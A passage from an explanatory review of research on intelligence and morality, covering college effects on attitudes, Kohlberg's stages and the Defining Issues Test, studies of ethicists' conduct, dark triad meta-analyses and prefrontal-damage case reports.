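Here C is 1 for people who went to college and 0 for everyone else, so the effect of IQ is b for people who did not go and b + d for people who did. In Minnesota, b was close to zero and d was negative. An analysis that holds education constant but leaves out the last term gives a single effect for everyone. If b = 0, d = −0.2, and the two groups have equal size and spread of ability, that single effect would be −0.1, although the correct effects are 0 and −0.2. Hodson and Busseri adjusted for education in this way, so their figures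 do not rule out a similar pattern in Britain.

College may not have caused the change. The brightest students may choose more demanding courses or more liberal campuses, and people who skip college often marry and have children earlier, which could make them more traditional. The participants were also mostly white people from one part of the United States. Onraet and colleagues describe a study that found a link before college age. Lower verbal ability at 12 or 13 predicted more authoritarian attitudes five years later, but lower numerical ability did not.

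Comparisons within families have also given conflicting results. In *Reconsidering the Relationship Between Intelligence and Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Ruks, Kandler and colleagues (2026) compared twins who differed in ability and concluded that the role of intelligence in fostering liberal attitudes is "often overstated". But in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, controlling for family reduced the effect of IQ on a combined measure of left-wing views only from 0.35 to 0.26, though the lower figure was narrowly significant. Intelligence may well have some effect of its own, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

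### Absorbing the surrounding values

Isen and colleagues think bright students changed most because they were best at learning what their teachers wanted them to learn. American colleges encourage students to question tradition, so the brightest students may come to question it most. On this view, intelligence helps people absorb the values around them, whatever those values are. This would explain why ability was unrelated to traditionalism at 17, when the participants had grown up in homes with different values.

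The psychologist Michael Woodley has proposed a version based more on self-interest, the cultural mediation hypothesis. In his account, intelligent people see more clearly that they would benefit from holding their society's dominant views, and so they move towards those views. Both versions imply that intelligent people should be more conservative than others where conservative values prevail. The usual explanation, that people of low intelligence prefer tradition because it makes a confusing world simpler, implies that intelligent people should be less traditional everywhere.

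Few researchers have tested this outside liberal Western countries. Onraet and colleagues know of only one study that supports Woodley's prediction. It covered 100 white South African students in 1990, near the end of apartheid. More able students tended to be more conservative, with a correlation of 0.20, but the margin of error ran from 0 to 0.38, and the result did not hold for every test of ability.

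Wodtke's American data contain a similar hint. The Royal Gazette reports that among the oldest white respondents, born around 1910, intelligence was not associated with more favourable views of black people. These respondents grew up when open racism was respectable, so intelligent children had no tolerant consensus to absorb. The evidence would be stronger if the more intelligent members of that generation had been more racist than the rest.

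Laboratory research suggests how absorption could work. *More intelligent people are quicker to learn (and unlearn) social stereotypes* (Young, 2017) describes research in which people who were good at detecting patterns were more likely to learn and apply stereotypes about social groups, but also quicker to drop them when the evidence changed. The same skill could make a person more prejudiced in one setting and less prejudiced in another.

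In Onraet and colleagues' review, prejudice correlated −0.26 with tests of vocabulary and acquired knowledge and −0.15 with tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, although the difference was not statistically significant. A stronger link with vocabulary would also fit the idea that intelligent people pick up more of their culture's views, since a large vocabulary is a sign that someone has absorbed a lot from their culture. But verbal skill might also help people follow a good argument against prejudice, in which case their views would improve because they had learned something true.

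The surveys do not distinguish students who were persuaded of their new views from those who adopted them for social advantage. Isen and colleagues raise the possibility that intelligent students notice which views carry prestige at a university and adjust their "surface beliefs" to match. Students who had only adapted should gradually lose the new views after moving somewhere those views are unpopular, whereas students who had been persuaded should keep them. The Minnesota participants were only 29 at the last survey, and nobody had grouped them by whether their later surroundings rewarded the views they had picked up at college.

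## Tests of moral reasoning

Surveys record which moral views people hold, but a person can hold a view for good reasons or bad ones. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought the reasons were a better measure of moral maturity. From the late 1950s he interviewed young people about hypothetical dilemmas and studied how they justified their answers. By adolescence, intelligent people do well on such tests. It is less clear whether their scores measure anything apart from intelligence, or whether people who reason better also behave better.

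### Kohlberg's stages

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer. A druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest. Should Heinz steal the drug?

Kohlberg sorted people's reasons for saying yes or no into six stages, and a person could argue for either choice at any stage. The answers below are simplified illustrations.

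| Level | Stage | Heinz should steal it | Heinz should not steal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1. Punishment | People will blame him if she dies | He will go to prison |
| | 2. Self-interest and exchange | He needs her, and he can pay the druggist later | Prison would cost him more than he would gain |
| Conventional | 3. Approval | A good husband looks after his wife | His family would be ashamed of a thief |
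| | 4. Law and duty | He took on a duty to her when he married | Society cannot work if people break laws when it suits them |
| Postconventional | 5. Rights and fair procedures | Property laws exist to serve people, whose right to life comes first | The law protects everyone's rights, so he should campaign to change it |
| | 6. Universal principles | He would want this rule even if he were the druggist | Other patients may need the drug as much, and their lives count equally |

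Kohlberg defined the postconventional level of moral reasoning as the one at which people look for principles that hold "apart from the authority of the groups or people holding these principles" (quoted in Dunkel, Gladden and Mathes, 2016, *Sex Differences in Moral Reasoning*). Someone at this level may feel obliged to break an unjust law, whereas someone at the conventional level judges by the law or the group's expectations.

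Kohlberg believed that people move through the stages in order and that each stage requires a certain level of logical thinking, but that logical ability alone is not enough to reach it. On this account, good moral reasoners should be fairly intelligent, but many intelligent people could remain at the lower stages. According to Dunkel and colleagues, age is the best predictor of a person's stage, and intelligence is among the main other predictors researchers have studied.

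Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) point out in *DIT2* that interviewees may have little insight into how they reach a moral judgement, and may repeat whatever they think psychologists believe. Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like John Rawls, the philosopher whose theory of justice shaped Kohlberg's idea of the highest stage. The psychologist Carol Gilligan's interviewees sounded like feminists, and a third team's said they didn't deliberate about their moral actions at all.

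### Scoring the Defining Issues Test

James Rest's alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT), first appeared in 1974. Participants read a dilemma such as Heinz's and then 12 short considerations, for instance whether a community should uphold its laws. They rate how important each one is and rank the four that matter most. The consideration in first place earns four points, the next three, then two and one, which makes ten points per dilemma. The usual score, P, is the percentage of points that go to postconventional considerations:

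P = 100 × (points for postconventional considerations)/(10 × number of dilemmas).

Suppose someone taking the original six-dilemma test ranks postconventional considerations first and third for Heinz, which earns 4 + 2 = 6 points. If their rankings of postconventional considerations in the other five dilemmas earn another 21 points, their score is 100 × 27/60 = 45. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* describes a newer index, N2, which also reflects how far people rate self-interested considerations below postconventional ones. Some of the items sound lofty but are meaningless, and Rest's team included them to catch people who choose whatever seems impressive.

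The genuine considerations are deliberately brief and cryptic. Participants have to recognise an argument from a few words, which suggests that a good vocabulary would help. People with more education tend to score higher. Rest and colleagues report average P scores of 23 for ninth-grade pupils, 29 for new college students, 34 for students finishing college and 54 for a group of mostly trainee dentists and seminary students.

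In the test's early days, professional philosophers and political scientists scored so high that Rest used them to mark the top of the scale. They may reason best about morality, or the test may reward ways of arguing that their disciplines teach. Nicholas Emler and colleagues (1983) suspected that the test mainly measures political ideology. They asked students to fill it in as a left-wing radical would, and conservative students' scores rose. This suggests that those students were already capable of postconventional thought, since they could produce it on request.

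Rest and colleagues reply that the scores predict support for civil liberties even among people with similar politics and religious beliefs. With these held constant, P correlated 0.40 with a questionnaire on subjects such as free speech, abortion and the rights of suspects, so the test measures more than political identity. But a person can think carefully about abortion or euthanasia and still reject the civil-liberties position, so holding that position is weak evidence of better reasoning.

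### Gifted adolescents and verbal ability

The psychologist David Lykken had asked whether the Defining Issues Test measures anything besides verbal ability. Sanders et al. (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability*, examined this question in two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher than peers of average ability and college freshmen four or five years older. Their advantage appeared to come from their verbal ability and not from any of the other psychological traits studied. Sanders et al. found no support for treating the test as distinct from ordinary measures of verbal ability, and they advised anyone studying moral reasoning to measure verbal ability too.

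The test's makers at the Center for the Study of Ethical Development disagree, citing a 1999 analysis in which the scores predicted other outcomes even after accounting for verbal ability and general intelligence. Both findings could be right. Verbal ability may explain why gifted adolescents score so high, while the remaining differences in scores still predict other outcomes. But only one of the seven standards by which the makers judge the test concerns how people behave. The others include differences between education groups, gains during college and political attitudes.

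Derryberry, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores*, gave 117 people the DIT and an intelligence test with separate scores for crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and vocabulary) and fluid intelligence (skill at unfamiliar problems). DIT scores overlapped considerably with crystallised intelligence but were hardly related to fluid intelligence, except at advanced levels of moral judgement. Derryberry and colleagues concluded that the two tests were separate sources of information.

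We would expect a link with acquired knowledge if people mostly learn postconventional arguments from their surroundings. Schools and colleges teach ideas like due process and minority rights, and students who absorb more of this teaching will recognise more of those ideas on a multiple-choice test. That would fit the Minnesota findings on political attitudes, where the brightest students changed most at college. Someone working out the same principles alone would need fluid reasoning, which may be why it matters more near the top of the scale.

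Other studies confirm that gifted adolescents score well on moral judgement. *Moral Judgment Developmental Differences between Gifted Youth and College Students* (Derryberry, Wilson and Snyder, 2005) compared 97 gifted young people with 140 college students. The gifted group scored higher on moral judgement, but also on a college entrance test, aspects of personality, and the tendency to look for complex explanations of other people's behaviour. These other differences make it harder to say why the group did better on moral judgement. Lee and Olszewski-Kubilius studied more than 200 gifted high school students, who scored on moral judgement like people with master's or professional degrees but below the norm on managing stress and controlling impulses. If poor self-control leads to crime, as the evidence on violence suggests, a high score for moral judgement is limited evidence that someone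 will behave well.

*Intelligence and Moral Development* criticises much of this research for equating giftedness with intelligence. Programmes for gifted children use different selection criteria, sometimes including musical talent or a teacher's recommendation, and teachers may favour hard-working children from prosperous homes. A 2022 Spanish study compared 21 children of high ability with 23 others aged 8 to 10. An unspecified professional had judged which children were highly able, and none of the children took a standard intelligence test.

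The review also describes results that do not fit a simple link between intelligence and moral reasoning. In a 1956 study, older children of average intelligence outscored younger children of high intelligence on two of four parts of a moral judgement interview, so a few years of age can outweigh a large difference in ability during childhood. Darcia Narvaez (1993) found that pupils of high academic ability tended to have higher DIT scores, but that academic ability did not predict the scores consistently, which is roughly the pattern Kohlberg expected.

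### Moral motivation in young children

Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016) avoided several of these faults. They gave intelligence tests to all 129 participants, German children aged six to nearly nine. About half came from programmes for gifted children and half from ordinary primary schools. They also replaced Kohlberg's remote dilemmas with four picture stories about things children do, such as stealing another child's sweets or refusing to share.

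Every child said that every act was wrong. The researchers then asked how the children would feel if they had done each act themselves, and why. A child who expected to feel good scored 0 for moral motivation on that story. A child who expected to feel bad scored 2 if the reason was that the act was unfair or hurtful, and 1 for any other reason, such as fear of the teacher. This scoring separates knowing a rule from caring about it, since a child can know that stealing is wrong and still expect a thief to be pleased with the sweets.

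Intelligence had no clear relation to the reasons the children gave for calling the acts wrong. Its correlation was 0.04 with moral motivation and −0.03 with a measure of guilt. *Intelligence and Moral Development* criticizes the lack of information on reliability, but it also reports that a second researcher coded a quarter of the interviews and agreed closely with the first. Its objection that the intelligence test covered only reasoning with shapes is stronger, because such a test would miss the connection if moral reasoning depends mainly on verbal ability.

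The sample was also small, at about 125 children, so a correlation of 0.04 has a margin of error from roughly −0.14 to 0.21. This is good evidence against a strong link between intelligence and moral motivation at this age, but it does not exclude one as large as the links with crime and charitable giving in adults. The children also only predicted their own feelings, and a six-year-old's prediction may be a poor guide to what the child would do with the sweets.

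### Sacrificing one person to save several

Some researchers have tried to test moral reasoning with dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. Consequentialists judge an act by its overall outcome, while deontologists hold that some acts, like killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome. According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, the deontological answer usually comes from a quick emotional reaction and the consequentialist one from deliberate reasoning. If so, people who reason more, or better, should be more willing to sacrifice one person to save the others.

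In *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) argue that a prediction about people's willingness to stop and think is different from one about their ability to do it well. A person needs both. Most earlier researchers used the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem and depends on both. Those researchers' results conflict. In one early study with only 41 participants, scores correlated 0.39 with consequentialist answers. In three larger samples, the correlations were 0.15, 0.00 and 0.08. The average weighted by sample size is about 0.09, so any effect of reflectiveness is probably small.

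Bostyn and colleagues used purer measures of ability. Two groups of Belgian students solved logic problems, and a group of North Americans took a vocabulary test. As mentioned earlier, they found no association, but this could have been due to a lack of data, so they also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the results. It favoured no relation over a positive one by 7.2 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 88% confident that there is no relation. The Bayes factor depends on the size of effect expected beforehand. Under other reasonable assumptions it ranged from 2.7 to 199.5, always in favour of no relation.

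One suggestion is that willingness to reflect might matter without ability because reflective people take longer, which gives their first emotional reaction time to fade. Almost everyone can easily see that five lives are more than one.

A willingness to sacrifice someone is also a doubtful sign of moral progress. People with more empathic concern tend to reject the sacrifice, apparently because they recoil from doing the harm themselves. A person might therefore accept it out of concern for the five or because killing does not trouble them much, and the answer alone does not show which. Bostyn and colleagues allow that intelligence could still be related to other kinds of consequentialist thinking, such as giving strangers' welfare the same weight as one's own.

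### Moral judgement and ordinary conduct

Psychopaths can state what is right without doing it, and ordinary people also fall short of their own judgements. In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed studies that compared people's stage of moral reasoning with their behaviour. About three-quarters of some 75 studies found that people at higher stages behaved better. The evidence was clearest for delinquents, who tended to reason at lower stages than other young people, and weaker for honesty and altruism. People at higher stages were also better at resisting pressure to change a stated judgement, but Blasi found little sign that postconventional thinkers resisted pressure better than others when they had to act.

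Counting studies does not show how large the difference is. The same problem affects the evidence on the DIT. Rest and colleagues reported that DIT scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of behaviour, while the Center for the Study of Ethical Development puts the count at 37 of 47.

Geert Jan Stams and colleagues (2006) carried out a meta-analysis of 50 studies and found that juvenile delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations below other young people on moral judgement. They concluded that the link remained after they allowed for intelligence, age and social background. The gap was wider for delinquents in custody, so some of it may reflect life in an institution. A meta-analysis by Eveline van Vugt and colleagues (2011) found that offenders with more mature moral reasoning were less likely to reoffend, with a correlation of about 0.2 in size.

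Better moral reasoning could therefore explain part of the link between intelligence and crime, but probably not most of it. If one boy in ten were delinquent, a gap of 0.76 standard deviations would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22 between moral judgement and delinquency. Under the generous assumptions that intelligence correlates 0.5 with moral judgement and that moral judgement directly affects delinquency, this route would produce a correlation between intelligence and delinquency of about 0.11 in size (0.5 × 0.22), roughly half of what criminologists usually find.

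### Ethics professors

If skill in moral reasoning strongly improved conduct, professors of ethics should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have compared them with other professors in a series of studies. Schwitzgebel (2009) found that recent, fairly obscure ethics books, which mostly professors and advanced students borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing from libraries than similar books in other areas of philosophy. Missing books aren't always stolen, but the result doesn't support the idea that ethicists are more honest. Public records showed that ethicists voted about as often as other professors.

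Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) then surveyed professors in five American states about conduct such as giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some of the answers against direct evidence. Ethicists held stricter views on several matters but did not behave clearly better on any of them. About 60% of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the remaining professors. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same, except that the ethicists there reported eating less meat.

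We can infer little about people in general from these studies, because everyone in them is highly educated and used to argument. If moral reflection mostly affects people with less education and practice in argument, a comparison among professors would miss most of the effect, because professors vary too little in either. The studies also cannot show how the ethicists would have behaved in another career, and people who find it hard to behave well may be drawn to ethics.

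One experiment gives a more hopeful result. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned more than a thousand philosophy students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. They then examined campus dining records for the students whose purchases they could trace. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and did not change among the others. The class on meat seems to have changed behaviour a little, at least for the weeks that the records covered, though some students may have responded more to their classmates' opinions than to the argument.

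### How moral arguments might change institutions

Rationalists, who think that reasoning improves conduct, can reply that it has effects these studies don't measure. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argues that people who have to justify their behaviour to others must give reasons that others could accept, and that applying those reasons consistently requires them to count strangers' interests as well as their own. The psychologist Steven Pinker builds on this idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that published arguments against torture, slavery and cruel punishment helped to end these practices over generations by persuading enough readers and lawmakers.

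This would explain why ethicists behave like their colleagues. An argument that changes the law or public opinion changes everyone's behaviour, including that of people who have never heard it, so comparing ethicists with their colleagues would show no difference. The reply also fits the DIT fairly well. Rest and colleagues say that their approach is about "macromorality", the fairness of laws and institutions, more than about how people treat each other day to day. Such a test might predict whether someone supports a fair trial for a stranger but not whether they answer a student's email.

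It is hard to show that the arguments caused the reforms. Pinker gives much credit to Cesare Beccaria, whose *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) attacked torture and the death penalty. Grand Duke Leopold of Tuscany, who admired such ideas, abolished both in 1786. But Prussia had abolished judicial torture ten years before the book appeared, and the legal historian John Langbein has argued that torture declined mainly because courts no longer needed a confession to punish a suspect. Even in Tuscany, the reform did not depend on officials learning to reason better, because until Tuscany brought back the death penalty for some crimes in 1790, no judge there could order an execution, whatever his stage of moral development.

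## Questionnaires on manipulative and callous personality

Personality psychologists use questionnaires to measure how willing people are to exploit others when they can. The answers concern what a person wants from other people and how much other people's interests count to them, so they are closer to values than a criminal record or a moral reasoning score is.

### The dark triad

In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped three overlapping traits under the name "dark triad". In one common measure, the Short Dark Triad, people rate how far they agree with each of 27 statements.

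| Trait | What it involves | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Cynicism and calculated manipulation | "It's wise to keep track of information that you can use against people later" |
| Narcissism | Superiority and entitlement | "I insist on getting the respect I deserve" |
| Psychopathy | Callousness, recklessness and lack of remorse | "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" |

These traits vary by degree in the general population. Most people with high scores have no diagnosis, and *Psychometric Properties of the Slovak Version of Short Dark Triad* describes them as "a common part of the wider society".

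*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) describes two opposite predictions about how Dark Triad traits relate to intelligence. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that more intelligent people are more exploitative because they can succeed at it. Paulhus and Williams had suggested that clever people suffer less for treating others badly. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people turn to manipulation when they cannot get ahead by respectable means, so the traits should be more common among less intelligent people.

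### Two reviews of the evidence

O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 independent samples with 10,313 people, nearly all in the United States or Canada, and left out prisoners and psychiatric patients. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits were between −0.05 and 0.03, and none was statistically significant, so neither hypothesis fits people in general.

Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, drew on 143 studies, including many of offenders.

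| Trait | Estimates pooled | People | Average correlation with intelligence | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 152 | 34,253 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Machiavellianism | 15 | 1,901 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Narcissism | 13 | 2,634 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.06 |

Only the figure for psychopathy is distinguishable from zero, and it is tiny. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the more intelligent of two people would have the higher psychopathy score about 48% of the time.

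Results varied between studies more than chance would explain. O'Boyle and colleagues found that Machiavellianism correlated 0.08 with intelligence among students but −0.04 among other adults. The correlations also varied with the participants' age and sex and with the choice of intelligence test, though the researchers warn that they had few studies for these comparisons. Michels tested similar explanations for psychopathy, but they accounted for little of the variation.

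Within psychopathy, the impulsive, thrill-seeking and law-breaking side had a small negative correlation with intelligence, while the interpersonal side, which includes superficial charm and manipulation, had none. More intelligent people therefore seem slightly less reckless than others, but about equally manipulative.

One of Michels's results looks much stronger, a correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and IQ in the combined raw data of 966 people from seven research teams. In most of the separate data sets, the correlation was only about −0.1. Michels suggests that the difference is due to range restriction, since people in a single institution may be too alike for the full relation to appear.

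Pooling can also create a correlation out of differences between institutions. Suppose that two groups of equal size have average psychopathy scores of 20 and 30 and average IQs of 98 and 88. Within each group, the standard deviations are 6 and 12 and the correlation is −0.1. In the combined data the correlation becomes

r = (−0.1 × 6 × 12 − 5 × 5)/(√(6² + 5²) × √(12² + 5²)) = −32.2/101.5 = −0.32.

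The 5s are each group's distance from the overall averages. These invented groups have nearly the same overall averages and spread as Michels's real data. The real sets came from groups including female prisoners, young German inmates and sexual offenders in civil commitment, who may differ in things like schooling and drug use. Michels trusts the average of the larger set of studies more, which seems right.

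### Machiavellians and unfamiliar problems

The psychologist Christopher Kowalski and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had used the wrong kind of intelligence test, because plotting against people should require fluid intelligence (skill at unfamiliar problems) more than vocabulary or general knowledge. They tested 128 Polish high school students, and PsyPost reports that those with more Machiavellian attitudes tended to have higher fluid intelligence. Narcissism and psychopathy were not significantly related to fluid intelligence.

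The students had above-average IQs, and Kowalski advised caution. A much larger synthesis, *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), gives some support for a link with fluid ability. Machiavellianism correlated 0.01 with general ability but 0.20 with fluid ability, although the 0.20 comes from only three samples with 1,070 people. In 53 samples with 71,738 people, fluid ability also correlated 0.09 with being *non*-manipulative, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who reason well are more manipulative. Michels did not find that using verbal or non-verbal tests made a meaningful difference. A small link between fluid intelligence and Machiavellianism is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

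### A dissenting result

Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found a more favourable pattern for intelligent people in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, a study for Clearer Thinking, a website that offers psychological tests. Among 701 people, IQ correlated −0.20 with narcissism, −0.24 with sadism (measured instead of psychopathy) and −0.02 with Machiavellianism.

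The result for sadism matters because sadism is the closest of these traits to a bad final goal. A sadist enjoys other people's pain, whereas a Machiavellian may hurt them only as a means to something else.

But careless answers could produce such a correlation. Most people firmly reject sadistic statements, so someone who answers at random will look unusually sadistic and will also do badly on the intelligence test. Suppose a tenth of participants answer this way, averaging 3 on a five-point sadism scale where everyone else averages 1.5, and scoring 20 IQ points lower. If standard deviations are 0.6 on the sadism scale and 15 on the IQ test within both groups, the overall correlation is −0.22 even though sadism and intelligence are unrelated within each group. Careless answers would matter less for Machiavellianism, where people usually score nearer the middle of the scale. Erceg and colleagues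 say they are unsure why their findings differ from the meta-analyses. Until other researchers replicate the result with careless participants screened out, the meta-analyses are the better guide.

### Agreeableness and honesty-humility

Questionnaires on ordinary personality also cover kindness and honesty. The most widely used model has five broad traits. One of them, agreeableness, includes compassion, politeness and cooperation. A rival model, HEXACO, adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility. People low in it are willing to flatter, cheat and take more than their share. Michels cites evidence that low honesty-humility is the common core of the dark triad.

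Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of more than 162,000 people and examined both models. Stewart-Williams quotes their conclusion that "intelligence is relatively unrelated to whether someone is a kind and moral person". Michels reports that earlier research found no relation between honesty-humility and cognitive ability.

Stanek and Ones reached a similar result for agreeableness, with more detail on its parts. Their figures include an upward correction for measurement error.

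| Trait | Correlation with general ability | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness overall | −0.01 | 329,621 |
| Cooperation | 0.00 | 9,513 |
| Lack of aggression | 0.00 | 23,318 |
| Politeness | 0.00 | 7,747 |
| Modesty | −0.13 | 18,561 |
| Compassion | 0.26 | 357,568 |

Able people may score lower on modesty just because they are right to think that they are good at things, which would not reflect badly on them. Compassion is the exception. In their book *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones treat its link with intelligence as real, and suggest that helping people outside the family builds up goodwill that later supports the helper.

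However, almost all the data on compassion come from Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high school students that supplied about 354,500 of the 357,568 people. When Stanek and Ones exclude it in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation between intelligence and compassion falls from 0.26 to −0.01.

Project Talent has the advantage of a large, representative sample. But leaving it out also weakens the correlation between ability and industriousness from 0.32 to 0.13, and the correlation with being uneven-tempered from −0.29 to −0.08. The abler students in this survey seem to have described themselves more favourably in several respects. They may really have been kinder, calmer and harder-working. They may also have been better at recognising the attractive answer, or have based their answers on more praise from teachers. The remaining 16 samples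 show no sign of a link between intelligence and compassion, but they contain only 3,021 people, too few to exclude a weak one.

### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage one's own and others' emotions, is more clearly related to the dark traits. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 studies and found that emotional intelligence correlated −0.29 with Machiavellianism, −0.17 with psychopathy and 0.02 with narcissism.

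Emotional intelligence differs from general intelligence (g), so someone who completes patterns quickly may still be slow to notice that a friend is upset. Some researchers measure emotional intelligence with problems that have right and wrong answers, as in an intelligence test, while others ask people to describe their own emotional skills. Scores from the two methods correlate at only 0.12 to 0.23, so the methods can hardly be measuring the same thing. The self-descriptions in particular overlap heavily with a generally attractive personality.

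Miao and colleagues nevertheless found similar results with both methods. For Machiavellianism, the correlation was −0.31 with the problem-based tests and −0.27 with self-descriptions. This counts against the popular idea that manipulative people are especially good at reading others. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a later meta-analysis, also found that Machiavellians were, if anything, slightly worse than others at understanding what people feel, with a correlation of −0.09.

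The link is partly built into the measures, though, because many researchers treat empathy as a core part of emotional intelligence, and a lack of empathy is part of what psychopathy means. The correlation also depends heavily on how psychopathy is measured. It was −0.43 with the Dirty Dozen, a very short dark triad questionnaire, but only −0.03 with the Psychopathy Checklist, which trained assessors fill in from interviews and case files. So the finding doesn't show that becoming better at reading emotions would make a callous person kind. Someone who takes no interest in other people's feelings may get little practice at understanding them.

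### What an average near zero can hide

All the self-report studies depend on people admitting to unattractive traits. O'Boyle and colleagues warn that people are prone to distort their answers to statements about manipulation and callousness, and a skilled manipulator has more reason than most to do so. If intelligent people are better at spotting the respectable answer, they might be more exploitative than others without their scores showing it.

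Suppose that intelligence really correlates 0.15 with Machiavellianism, but faking hides the relation. If the amount by which people understate the trait has half the standard deviation of the trait, understatement would have to correlate 0.3 with intelligence to reduce the observed correlation to zero (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15). That is conceivable for job applicants, who have something to gain, but less plausible for anonymous volunteers. Faking would also have to cancel the real relation almost exactly for several traits, since cooperation, politeness and lack of aggression all have correlations near zero too. Ratings by friends or coworkers, which O'Boyle and colleagues recommend, would be a better check.

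Range restriction is a smaller worry. Many of the samples were students, but restriction mostly shrinks a correlation in proportion, so it cannot reduce a strong relation to none. The adjustment made in the earlier study of nerve signals would raise a correlation of 0.05 only to about 0.07. Range restriction also would not explain why Machiavellianism goes with slightly higher ability among students and slightly lower ability among other adults.

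Those two results partly cancel in the overall average, and others may too. The evil genius and compensatory hypotheses could both be right about different people. If manipulation were most common at both ends of the ability range, the relation would be U-shaped and the correlation could be zero. Michels looked for a curve in the combined raw data on psychopathy. A straight line accounted for 10.4% of the variation in IQ and a curved one for 11.2%, so there was little sign of a U. There were too few data to check Machiavellianism and narcissism in the same way.

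Opposite effects can also cancel out within a single score. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* describes psychopathy as a mixture of boldness, meanness and disinhibition (poor impulse control). If intelligent people were a little bolder and a little less impulsive, their total scores would look average. Meanness matters most for values, but few of the studies in these reviews measured it separately.

### Similar traits, less crime

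Intelligent people commit fewer crimes, which seems odd if they are about as callous and manipulative as anyone else, because these traits predict bad conduct. In an earlier meta-analysis, O'Boyle and other colleagues found that people who scored higher on any of the three dark traits were more likely to steal from their employers, mistreat their coworkers or otherwise misbehave at work.

By a rough calculation, these traits can explain only about a tenth of the usual correlation of −0.2 between intelligence and offending. Intelligence correlates −0.075 with psychopathy. If psychopathy correlates 0.3 with offending, this route would produce a correlation between intelligence and offending of about −0.02 (0.3 × −0.075).

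Self-control and better lawful prospects, the causes proposed earlier, can keep even a ruthless person from breaking the law, but such a person may still cheat a business partner in ways the law allows. Michels's results for the two sides of psychopathy fit this account.

Criminal records could not show whether intelligent people avoid crime out of concern for others or out of prudence, but scores on honesty-humility bear on this question. To measure this trait, the HEXACO questionnaire has people rate statements such as one about whether they would be willing to steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught, which removes the prudent reasons for refusing. Intelligent people do not score clearly higher on the trait, as they should if their cleaner records came mainly from stronger scruples. However, the theft is hypothetical, and people may not know what they would do if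 they really had the chance.

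## Clinical cases in which intelligence and conscience come apart

Personality questionnaires compare large numbers of people, most of whom have at least some conscience. Doctors occasionally meet patients of normal or higher intelligence who seem to have none. One such patient is enough to show that the combination is possible in humans. But doctors write up patients because they are unusual, so case reports cannot show how common the combination is.

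Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injury affects the mind, call this pattern a dissociation. It could also arise if behaving well requires more of the ability that IQ tests measure, because slight damage would then ruin a person's conduct before it lowered their score. To rule this out, researchers look for people with the reverse pattern, who do badly on the tests but still care about others. The two patterns together are called a double dissociation.

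### Brain damage in infancy

In 1999 the neuropsychologist Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, had been damaged before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a brain tumour from the man when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well. As she grew up, the woman stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and was violent. Later she was dangerously insensitive to her own baby's needs. The man stole, ran up large debts, sometimes assaulted people and did nothing for a child he had fathered. Neither showed any guilt. Both came from stable, middle-class homes, and their siblings behaved normally, so upbringing is unlikely to be the cause.

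Both patients scored in the normal range on tests of general knowledge, mental arithmetic, verbal reasoning and memory. But they answered the Heinz dilemma at Kohlberg's preconventional level, reasoning mainly about how to avoid punishment. Most people outgrow this level by early adolescence. The patients had learned to read and do arithmetic at school but had apparently never properly learned the moral rules that the people around them taught.

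The two patients also did badly at a gambling game that affected nobody else's interests. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry unpredictable penalties that total $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card, with penalties that total $250 for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players come to prefer the $50 decks, and they start to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky card. The patients never developed that preference or the anticipatory sweating, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally.

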